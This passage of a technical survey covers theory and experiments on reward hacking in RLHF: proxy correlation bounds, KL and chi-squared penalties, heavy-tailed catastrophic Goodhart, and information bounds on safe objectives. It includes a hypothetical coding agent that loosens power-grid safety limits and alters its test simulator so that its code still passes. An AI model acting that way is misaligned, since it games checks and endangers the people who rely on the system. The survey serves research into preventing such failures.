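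Their theorem gives a lower limit on the change in true reward for any policy that stays within the base policy's range:

ΔU/σ_U ≥ (1/ρ) · [Δr̂/σ_r̂ − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)].

Here σ_r̂ is the standard deviation of r̂ under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the variance of w under the base policy, so it measures how unevenly training has changed the probabilities.

The proof is short. Standardise both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and call them R and V, for the learned and the true reward. The part of R that V does not account for is e = R − ρV, which has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ². By the covariance identity, the change in the average of e is its covariance with w. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so

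ΔR − ρ·ΔV ≤ √(1 − ρ²) · √χ².

Solving for ΔV gives the theorem. Unlike the exponential formula, it does not require exact optimisation.

In the three-answer example, ρ = 0.72. At λ = 1, the learned reward has risen by 0.86 standard deviations and χ² is 1.17, so the amount to subtract is √(0.48 × 1.17) = 0.75. Dividing the remaining 0.11 by 0.72 and multiplying by σ_U = 0.51 gives a guaranteed gain of 0.076, compared with an actual gain of 0.082. At λ = 0.5, the learned reward has risen by 2.86 standard deviations, but the amount to subtract is 3.69. The theorem therefore guarantees no gain, which is correct because the true reward has fallen by 0.53.

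The condition for a guaranteed gain has the same form as Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule. The correlation between r̂ and U is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 44 degrees here. The theorem guarantees a gain as long as the cosine of the angle between r̂ and the policy's movement exceeds the sine of the angle between r̂ and U. The main difference is that Laidlaw and colleagues weight each answer by how often the base policy gives it, so a mistake about a rare answer hardly affects the angle until training makes that answer common.

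The theorem suggests an objective for training:

maximise E_π[r̂] − σ_r̂·√(1 − ρ²)·√χ².

The base policy scores zero on the bound, so a policy that maximises the bound cannot be worse than the base policy. In principle, this rules out reward hacking, but it does not guarantee an improvement. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy is better than the base policy on both rewards, but the bound is never above zero.

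Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the bound by solving for the worst case exactly. They consider every true reward that has correlation ρ with r̂ and a given mean and standard deviation under the base policy, find the one that is worst for the policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible against it. If g is the rise in the learned reward in standard deviations, the worst case is

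ΔU/σ_U = ρ·g − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − g²).

This bound is never weaker than the earlier one. In the example it gives a gain of 0.082 at λ = 1 and a loss of 0.53 at λ = 0.5, which are exactly the true figures. The match is exact because there are only three answers, so only two rewards with a given mean and standard deviation have a correlation of 0.72 with r̂, and U is the worse one. The other reward values the vague answer at 0.21, the correct one at 0.53 and the third at 5.17, and training at λ = 1 would have raised it by 0.54. The correlation alone therefore doesn't determine whether the rare answer with the high score is very bad or very good. The worst-case method assumes it is very bad, and with thousands of possible answers that assumption can mean forgoing a good deal of real improvement.

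### Penalising unusual situations as well as unusual actions

Whether the penalty applies to actions or to the situations they lead to matters for an agent that acts over many steps, but not for a chatbot that gives single answers. At each step, an agent with a 1% chance of leaving a safe road behaves almost like one that never leaves it. After 500 steps, however, the probability that the first agent has left the road is over 99%.

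Laidlaw and colleagues therefore calculate the correlation and χ² over a policy's visit counts, which they call its occupancy measure. In their simulation of a patient with diabetes, the proxy prioritises reducing the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step stays close to it in its actions, but the patient's blood glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can yield a general lower bound like theirs.

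They tested the penalties in five environments: traffic, diabetes, a simulated pandemic, a small grid world and a language model. In the pandemic, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out political costs. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where it sees all the tomatoes as watered. For the language model, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

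| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
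| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions | not tested |

Optimising without a penalty produced a worse policy than the base policy every time, although all five proxies correlated with the true reward. Penalising unusual states helped most in the glucose task. Penalties on actions did not help there, while the χ² penalty on states and actions recovered 86% of the possible gain. In the pandemic task, it recovered only 11%. Staying near the base policy prevented a disastrous result in that task, but it also prevented most of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved.

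The case for χ² over KL is weaker in the language-model test. In theory, χ² penalises rare answers much more heavily because it averages w, while KL averages the logarithm of w. When λ falls from 1 to 0.5 in the three-answer example, KL rises from 0.27 to 1.97, but χ² rises from 1.17 to 28.2. In the language-model test, however, the difference between 16.81 and 16.94 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, 0.27. The "true" reward that stood in for U in this experiment was also an imperfect model. Laidlaw and colleagues decided against training the language model on it because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

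They also picked the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which helped every penalty in the table. A developer who cannot observe the true reward could not choose the weight this way.

The occupancy penalty is also difficult to implement. Developers cannot calculate w for whole situations directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's and estimated w from its output. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained this way still visited some states and actions that the base policy never reached, because the second network had too little training. The theorem does not apply to such policies. Training the second network for longer greatly reduced the problem in some environments.

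In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, their worst-case method achieved better worst-case rewards than the earlier method, as one would expect because it optimises the worst case, and its true rewards were broadly competitive. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features did better still when those features were the right ones, but did worse when the true reward depended on features that were missing from training.

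### Data coverage and pessimism

Correlation is a property of a finished reward model, whereas another group of theorems concerns how many comparisons developers need beforehand, and of which answers. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of an answer, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with that reward. Under these assumptions, the true reward is h and judgement error is zero.

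The fitted weights provably approach the true ones as the number of comparisons, n, grows, with an error of order √(d/n). But this holds only in the directions that the comparisons cover. If the compared answers never differ in some feature, the data contain no information about its weight.

Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which a policy that picks the highest-scoring answer loses at least 0.1 points on average, however many comparisons the developers collect. To see how this can happen in a simpler case, suppose that people have compared answers A and B thousands of times but A and C only once, and that C's true reward is one point lower than A's. C has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If it wins, the fitted reward puts C as far above A as the model allows, and the policy always picks C, even if people compare A and B many more times.

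The remedy is to be pessimistic about the reward instead of using the best estimate of it. The algorithm considers every reward that fits the data reasonably well, scores each policy by its lowest value under any of these rewards, and chooses the policy with the highest score. An answer that people have compared only once could still be very bad, so it gets a low score. In the case with four answers, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

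In general, with high probability, the regret of the pessimistic policy is at most a constant times

(1/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) · (a measure of how poorly the data cover the best policy's answers),

up to a small correction. Here δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Zhu and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on the dependence on n, d and coverage by more than a constant factor. The result also holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well. If the data cover the base policy's answers, this rules out falling far below it.

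The factor 1/γ grows exponentially with the largest possible reward, and is already about 150 when rewards can reach 5. When one answer has a much higher reward than another, people almost always pick it, so their choices give little information about how much better it is, and the algorithm needs far more data.

Zhu and colleagues see their theorem as a justification for the KL penalty, which also keeps the policy near answers that the data cover. The justification is loose, because their algorithm does not carry over directly to neural networks and because a KL penalty treats two answers the same if the base policy gives them equally often, even if people have compared one a thousand times and the other never.

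For reward models of any form, Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a more direct bound. If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of s on the distribution of prompts and answers it learned from, then its average error on the trained policy's answers is at most

√(1 + χ²) · s,

where χ² compares the trained policy's prompts and answers with that distribution. In the three-answer example s is 0.4. The bound is 0.59 at λ = 1, where the actual average error is 0.43, and 2.16 at λ = 0.5, where it is 2.15. It becomes almost exact there because nearly all of the error falls on one answer that training has made common.

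Tang and colleagues also split the multiplier √(1 + χ²) into a part for the change in prompts and a part for the change in answers. The first part can be large even if training barely alters the policy. For example, if medical questions made up 1% of the prompts in the comparison data but make up 25% in real use, and the mix of prompts is otherwise the same, the first part is 2.6.

The full theorem adds two errors to the reward model's own error. Developers measure a policy's average score on a limited sample of prompts and answers, which causes an error that more samples can reduce. They also commonly cap the estimated KL penalty for individual answers to keep training stable, which changes the objective. Extra evaluation doesn't correct that change, nor does it correct the reward model's error if it uses the same reward model.

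Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study only how well a trained policy performs on new prompts. They prove that a policy trained on n prompts falls short of the best possible policy by an amount of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, if the reward is a weighted sum of features and the prompts increasingly cover those features. They assume that the true reward is available during training, so the theorem supports the claim that good behaviour carries over from training prompts to similar new ones, but does not cover errors in r̂.

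### Measuring the match

To use any of these guarantees for a particular system, developers need a number that ordinary comparison data do not supply. Liu and colleagues write that the correlation can only be approximated and that there is no principled way to choose its value. In their experiments, they tried several values for each environment and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Tang and colleagues note that preference labels usually do not reveal the reward model's root-mean-square error. Zhu and colleagues can calculate coverage from the comparisons, but only because they assume that the relevant features are known.

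Suppose the developers in the three-answer example estimate the correlation by having experts score 50 answers from the base policy. There is a 61% chance that the sample contains no fabricated answer. In that case, the estimated correlation is exactly 1 and the recommended penalty is zero, because the learned reward is right about the other two answers. A larger sample would solve this problem, but detecting a mistake that the base policy makes once in a million answers would require a far larger one, and such rare mistakes can determine the outcome under strong optimisation.

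Even a perfect estimate would usually concern h, because the scores come from people. If the experts also believe the fabricated answer and give it 3 points, r̂ equals h on all three answers, so their true correlation is 1. The theorem then correctly guarantees that training at λ = 0.5 raises the judged reward by 1.57, but human intent, U, falls by 0.53.

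## Theorems on strong optimisation: extreme errors and missing information

Rare errors in a learned reward can be much larger than the 4-point overestimate for the fabricated answer. If there is no limit to their size, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high learned reward while barely differing from the base policy.

### Errors of unlimited size

Suppose that answers come from the base policy, and let X be a quantity such as an answer's score or the error in it. X is heavy-tailed if the probability of very high values shrinks more slowly than every exponential, so that

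e^(at) · P(X > t) → ∞ for every a > 0.

A random variable X is light-tailed if P(X > t) shrinks at least as fast as some exponential as t grows. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and a value more than 10 standard deviations above its mean has a probability of about 10⁻²³. If instead P(X > t) = 1/t³, X is heavy-tailed. It then exceeds 10 with a probability of one in a thousand and 100 with a probability of one in a million. Financial returns are an example of a heavy-tailed variable.

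*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty cannot bound the average learned reward if that reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the base policy. For any reward target and any KL budget, however small, some policy within the budget has an average learned reward above the target.

To construct such a policy, pick a high score t and a constant c. Multiply the probabilities of all answers that score above t by the same factor, so that together they have probability c/t, and scale down the rest to make room. Each of these answers scores more than t, so the average score rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is at most about

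(c/t) · log(1/P(X > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t. As t increases, the divergence therefore shrinks to zero, while the gain stays at c or above. For P(X > t) = 1/t³ the figures are as follows:

| Threshold t | Base probability of a higher score | New probability | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
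| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.0001% | 1,500 | 0.00005 |

The policy in the last row behaves like the base policy 99.9999% of the time. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the true reward U is light-tailed, its average cannot change much when the KL divergence from the base policy is small. The policy therefore has an enormous learned reward but almost the same true reward as the base policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the policy is no worse than the base policy.

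The argument also applies to language models because each step only adds a token to the text and the score depends only on the finished text. A model that chooses one token at a time can therefore produce any reweighting of whole answers.

The χ² divergence of the last section is much less forgiving, at about 100,000 for the policy in the first row.

With heavy tails, the penalised objective also has no best policy, whatever the penalty weight, because the average of exp(r̂/λ) is infinite. The outcome of training then depends on the algorithm. Kwa and colleagues expect that with a fixed λ, the learned reward and the KL divergence would probably grow together, which might allow U to rise as well. They are more pessimistic about holding the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Better answers and more frequent extreme answers both add to the divergence, but once the average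 score is very high, making the extreme answers more extreme raises that average with the least added divergence. This part of their argument rests on a toy model, not a theorem.

A learned reward with an upper limit avoids the problem, as does a checker that returns only pass or fail. But capping scores can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward ignores gains and losses beyond a certain size, which leaves it no incentive to seek the larger gains or avoid the larger losses.

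### Errors that are independent of the true reward

Light-tailed errors can be almost harmless if they are also independent of U. In the exact solution, an error ε multiplies an answer's probability by exp(ε/λ), but this factor cancels from the average of U if U and ε are independent under the base policy:

E_π[U] = E_π0[U · exp(U/λ)] / E_π0[exp(U/λ)].

Training on U itself with the same λ would give exactly this average. The errors move the policy further from π0 but do not reduce the true reward. As λ shrinks, the average approaches the maximum of U, or grows without limit if U has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues prove this result for light tails. The formula holds at every λ only if the tails are thinner than every exponential, as those of the normal distribution are.

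Kwa and colleagues find the same division when developers keep only the answers that score above a threshold. Suppose U is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table compares a normal error with the same standard deviation to a heavy-tailed error for which P(ε > t) = 1/t³.

| Learned score above | Average U, normal error | Average U, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
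| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With a normal error, even a very high score comes partly from luck and partly from quality. But a score of 100 with the heavy-tailed error is almost certainly due to a large error, so it gives hardly any information about U.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails in the three-answer example, where the only error is on the worst answer. Kwa and colleagues show that a much milder condition, that the error averages zero at every level of U, is not enough. In their counterexample, U is normal as above. Answers with U between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. The highest scores come almost entirely from the middling answers, whose scores vary more, so U cannot average more than 1 in the limit of strict selection.

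In earlier experiments with small reward models, strong optimisation lowered the true reward. Kwa and colleagues measured light tails in similar models, so they suspect that dependence between error and true reward is the main cause. Their theorem for light tails therefore describes a favourable case that reward models in practice do not seem to fit.

### Measurements of the tails

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, called Starling, with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B. Starling's scores for Llama's texts were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random strings. The distribution of Starling's scores for random strings was ambiguous.

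Sampling rarely finds the extreme cases that matter here, so they also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and Llama would generate it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and an average score less than 0.03 points higher, whereas the theorem requires a large gain in score for a small KL divergence. However, the search covered few of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

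Newer work has not settled the matter for current reward models. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) characterises the tail of a learned reward separately for each prompt, but it rescales scores to between 0 and 1 and uses "heavy tail" to mean that many answers score near the maximum. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL-regularised learning when the reward model is wrong, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

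A light-tailed learned reward does not guarantee light-tailed errors, either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, point out that the learned reward may have no extreme values while the true reward does. Suppose an agent's action scores 2 but destroys records worth a million points. The error is a million and two, although nothing in the distribution of scores looks unusual. Kwa and colleagues consider it unlikely that the true reward and the error are both heavy-tailed when the learned reward is not. That may be reasonable for the quality of a chatbot's prose, but it is harder to accept for agents that can do lasting damage.

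### Weak, strong and benign forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang keep only the options with the highest proxy scores and measure how well the proxy still correlates with the goal among them. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong if it becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful. In most of their results, the proxy's error is independent of the goal.

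If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential distribution, the goal rises to a plateau. An exponential error is memoryless, meaning that once it has passed any level, its expected excess over that level is the same as at the start. Raising the threshold beyond a certain point therefore selects for larger errors without changing the mix of goals. If both the goal and the error are normal, the correlation weakens extremely slowly and the goal keeps rising.

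When the proxy's error follows a power law, stricter selection on the proxy first raises the average goal value, then lowers it back to what it was without selection. The larger such an error already is, the larger its expected further excess. Options with a low goal value need a larger error to pass the selection threshold, so they tend to exceed it by more and get the highest scores. If the goal value also follows a power law, the outcome depends on whether it or the error has the thicker tail. If the goal value does, the proxy becomes an almost perfect guide to it among the highest-scoring options.

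When errors are thick-tailed, strong selection can be counterproductive even if the overall correlation is high. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule is that this can happen when the share selected is smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation before selection. This threshold is almost half of the options at ρ = 0.9 and 14% at ρ = 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

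They also simulated a recommender system and a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system shows. The proxy underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. But the algorithm with the highest proxy score achieved a satisfaction of 986, while the best algorithm achieved 56,539.

In their worst case, the error depends on the goal. Its tail is thicker at lower goal values, so stronger selection favours ever worse options and the expected goal value falls without limit. This happens even though the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every goal value.

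Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, revised the classification by adding the average value of the goal:

| Form | Correlation among the top scores | Average goal under ever stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
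| Strong | Not specified | Approaches its minimum |

In the 2024 paper, a goal that falls back to its unselected average was an example of the strong law. After the change, this case counts as weak because the goal stops well above its minimum. Catastrophic Goodhart is also weak in this sense.

The paper's main purpose is to allow errors that depend on the goal, and it works through two such cases. In the first, the goal and the error are jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the error. Selection then raises the goal without limit whether the two are positively or negatively related, so the law is benign. With a KL penalty, the approximation from the last section, ΔU ≈ Cov(U, r̂)/λ, becomes exact for every λ, so optimisation raises the goal whenever the initial covariance is positive.

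In the second case, the goal has an exponential distribution, and low values of the goal tend to come with large, heavy-tailed errors. The goal then falls to zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. When the smallest possible error is 1, the average goal above a threshold m is about 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. At m = 10, that is 0.01 for b = 3 but 0.0001 for b = 5. With a lighter tail, only options with a very low goal can produce an error of 10 or more. How the error depends on the goal can therefore matter more than how heavy the error's tail is, and measuring only the tail would miss this dependence.

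### How often the true reward can change direction

Many of these curves rise once and then fall. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) offer a general explanation in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They consider a family of policies in which one setting controls the strength of optimisation, such as the n in best-of-n sampling, where a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score.

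Their theorem has two main conditions. When the setting increases, the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one must be greater for answers with higher learned scores. The rate at which the logarithm of an answer's probability changes with the setting must also increase with its learned score. Best-of-n sampling and the exact solution with a KL penalty both meet these conditions. The theorem states that the average of any bounded true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

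The theorem is false in this generality. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the learned score and for those above the 99th, and 0 for all others. The average true reward is 0.41 with a single sample and 0.63 with the best of 3. It drops to 0.29 with the best of 25, then rises towards 1 as the number of samples grows. The proof applies a classical result about the average of a fixed function to a function that changes with the strength of optimisation.

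A narrower version holds. If the average true reward of answers with a given learned score rises and then falls as that score increases, the average over the policy's answers also changes direction at most once. The example with the fabricated answer meets this condition, since its true rewards are 0, 1 and −1 in order of learned score.

The extra condition matters when tuning the strength of optimisation. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses a sample of true rewards to find where their average stops rising. If there is only one turning point and it is a peak, the algorithm finds the best setting. In the counterexample, it could stop at n = 3 and miss the much better results at large n. If the pattern were reversed, a developer might see the true reward recover after a dip and wrongly conclude that further optimisation is safe.

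### What counts as a catastrophe

The discussion so far has concerned how wrong a learned reward can be about an answer. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) instead ask how much information about human intent a learned reward must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it, and they answer this for rewards that depend only on outcomes.

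The analysis starts with two reference points, with true rewards between −1 and 1. The contemporary value is the best average true reward that a policy can achieve if it is chosen without knowledge of the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot with random, untrained controls falls over, which is useless but does little damage. The primordial value is the true reward people get from an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximises a reward unrelated to anything they want. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

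In the cases that interest Marklund and colleagues, the primordial value is near zero and the contemporary value is well above it. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two. Unlike catastrophic Goodhart, such a catastrophe leaves people worse off than a useless agent would.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This requires competence, because an incompetent agent would struggle to get even one change accepted.

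The same three researchers later revised the definition in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. The upper reference point becomes the value of deploying no agent. The lower one, called orthogonal value, is the value of a course of events that is unrelated to human preferences and has the shortest possible description as a computer program. An agent's performance is catastrophic to degree η if it loses at least a fraction η of the difference between the two. The revised definition can distinguish a robot that breaks a vase from one that undoes centuries of progress.

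In a small grid world, the value without an agent is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5. For a city in the computer game Minecraft, an orthogonal outcome might be a world of random blocks or of empty air. Either would destroy everything the player had built, but a city designed to horrify the player would be worse. The definition depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could give the ideal city the shortest description.

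### How much a safe objective must contain

The earlier paper proves a lower bound on the mutual information between the learned reward r̂ and the true reward U, which is the number of bits r̂ contains about U. If designers convey what they want in a message of fixed length, the message must have at least as many bits as the lower bound.

An example makes the proof of the simplest case easier to follow. Suppose an agent will face one of a million equally likely prompts. Each prompt has its own set of answers. A share s of them are safe and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. Nothing about one answer reveals whether another is safe. The designers must fix r̂ before anyone knows which prompt will come up, and the agent then gives the answer to that prompt with the highest r̂.

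The designers therefore have to make a good choice for every prompt in advance. A choice made without any information about U is safe with probability s. To be safe with a higher probability v, the choice must contain at least

D(v ‖ s) = v · log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))

bits about the true rewards for that prompt. This is the KL divergence, in bits, between two biased coins. Because the prompts are unrelated, the requirements add up. Being very safe on some prompts and careless on others does not save any bits, because D curves upwards: for a given average v, the total is lowest when every prompt gets the same v. The total is therefore at least a million times D(v ‖ s).

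In the general theorem, the place of the million prompts is taken by the difficulty of reaching a particular outcome. For each outcome, imagine a capable agent that tries to bring it about, and average its chance of success over the environments it might face. Let p be the highest such chance for any outcome. If T is the safety threshold and b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, a safe reward must satisfy

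mutual information ≥ D(T ‖ b) / p.

The designers do not know in advance which outcomes will be within reach, so they need something like a contingency plan with 1/p entries.

For a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the reward must contain at least 2.3 million bits, or just under 0.3 megabytes. At one in a billion, the minimum is about 290 megabytes, and at one in a trillion, about 290 gigabytes. The baseline matters much less, since dividing it by ten adds only about 1.7 bits to D.

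The first of these figures is more than the comparisons of Ouyang and colleagues could have supplied. Even if each of their 33,000 rankings had covered nine answers, it would have contained at most 18.5 bits, and all of them together about 0.6 million bits. But their reward model started from a language model, which had already learned a great deal about what people want by training on text. A requirement of 0.3 megabytes is therefore no obstacle, but one of many terabytes might be, so the theorem's practical importance depends on how small p is.

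Marklund and colleagues argue that p is tiny for their coding agent, because an outcome there is the complete record of future prompts, data and logs, and any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable. They estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The estimate of the number of outcomes is plausible for complete records. The terabyte estimate requires a baseline much smaller than 0.01, because D reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are so rare that picking one out takes that many bits.

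### Testing the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the values of all others. Two records of the same year on the grid that differ by one character in a log file would then have values as unrelated as those of a normal year and a blackout. Reward models are fitted in order to generalise from a limited number of comparisons, and none could do so under this assumption.

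Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, which divides outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and values are independent across groups. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the highest chance of reaching any one group. They argue that grouping hardly helps, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, where the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable, p does not change.

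At the opposite extreme, suppose that a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is 63%, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7. Broad goals are often closer to this case. For example, it is usually possible to keep the lights on for a year, even though almost any particular record of the power grid over that year is unattainable.

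However, a group this broad probably does not have a single value. For example, "the lights stay on" includes years in which the agent disabled the safety limits and was lucky. The groups must be broad enough to reach in most environments and narrow enough to exclude such cases. The second theorem also assumes the groups are known, so it does not count the information needed to learn their boundaries. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work. Until then, the theorem supports the conditional claim that specifying a safe reward takes a great deal of information if what people value cannot be summarised in broad, attainable categories.

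The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what is attainable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* itself gives reasons to doubt a similar assumption. Past human effort has shaped the present state of the world to suit people, and evolution has matched some of their needs, such as oxygen, to what the world contains. The present state therefore contains information about what people want. A short instruction to leave everything else roughly as it is could prevent many disasters, whereas in the theorem's setting no short instruction can help much.

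Another assumption is that the agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for r̂ among all possible ones. Marklund and colleagues prove that weaker agents can avoid the problem. They use a KL penalty, like the one for language models, to penalise the agent for moving away from an even mixture of the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. With this penalty, however few bits the designers convey, some proxy and penalty weight give a better result than the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of these policies may turn out to be better than others.

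A little information is enough to raise expected value. Suppose one of two policies is worth 1 and the other 0, and nobody knows which is which. A hint that is right 55% of the time contains only 0.007 bits, but following it raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.55. Marklund and colleagues call their result Goldilocks' Law, because too much capability leads to catastrophe and too little achieves nothing. The theorem establishes that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, but not that the developers' own proxy is suitable, and the gain may be tiny.

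The last major assumption is that the designers fix the reward before the agent learns about its environment. In the example with a million prompts, most of the 2.3 million bits concern answers to prompts that never come up. If the agent could ask about its options after seeing the prompt, a few bits would be enough. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest learning preferences during use. Their bound is a much stronger argument against fixed objectives than against systems that keep consulting people.

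Consulting people helps only if their answers are informative. The working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies feedback that is biased on a small share α of inputs. It derives a minimum loss that shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons multiplied by α, so rarer biases take more data to resolve. If someone could flag the affected inputs, the learner could concentrate its questions there. However, the two worlds the paper compares can differ in both which action is better and the direction of the bias. If both are reversed, the reversals cancel, as they did for Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed judge, and the worlds produce identical feedback. No number of comparisons could then tell them apart, even with the affected inputs flagged.

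## Methods that treat a stated reward as evidence of intent

Marklund and colleagues' information bound applies when designers fix a reward in advance and an agent maximises it as though it were U. An agent could instead treat the reward, or anything else people write or do, as evidence about U and keep several possibilities for U open. It would then need an assumption about how people's intent leads to what they write or do. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without such an assumption, the same evidence fits any intent.

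### Inverse reward design

A designer who writes a reward function usually has certain situations in mind and checks that the reward works in them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) models this by assuming that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy reward if it leads to behaviour with a high true reward in the training environment.

In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps a robot takes on grass. Let w be the true weights and w̃ the weights the designer wrote. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals of a robot that optimises w̃ in the training environment. Then

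P(w̃ | w) = exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where β is larger for designers who are better at choosing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Bayes' rule gives the robot's belief about the true weights:

P(w | w̃) is proportional to P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Suppose a robot has to reach a target and loses 1 point for each step on dirt. The true penalty for a step on grass is either 1 or 5, with equal probability. The true penalty for a step on lava is either 1 or 100, and the robot initially assigns a 1% probability to 100. The training map has no lava and offers two routes, one with six steps of dirt and the other with three steps of grass. The designer writes a reward in which the penalty is 5 for grass and 1 for lava.

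With this reward, the robot takes the dirt route in training. If the true penalty for grass is 5, a designer with β = 1 almost always writes a reward that leads to this route. If the true penalty is 1, the designer does so only 5% of the time, by mistake. The robot therefore assigns a 95% probability to a grass penalty of 5. But the designer's figure for lava did not affect behaviour in training, so the robot's probabilities for lava do not change.

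In deployment, the robot can cross two squares of lava or take six steps on dirt. A robot that takes the written reward literally crosses the lava. A robot that maximises expected reward over its beliefs also crosses, because it loses 3.98 points on average by crossing and 6 by taking the dirt route. Uncertainty leads to caution here only if the robot is also averse to risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample possible rewards from the robot's beliefs and choose the route with the best worst case. If the samples include the higher penalty for lava, crossing loses 200 points in the worst case, so the robot takes the dirt route.

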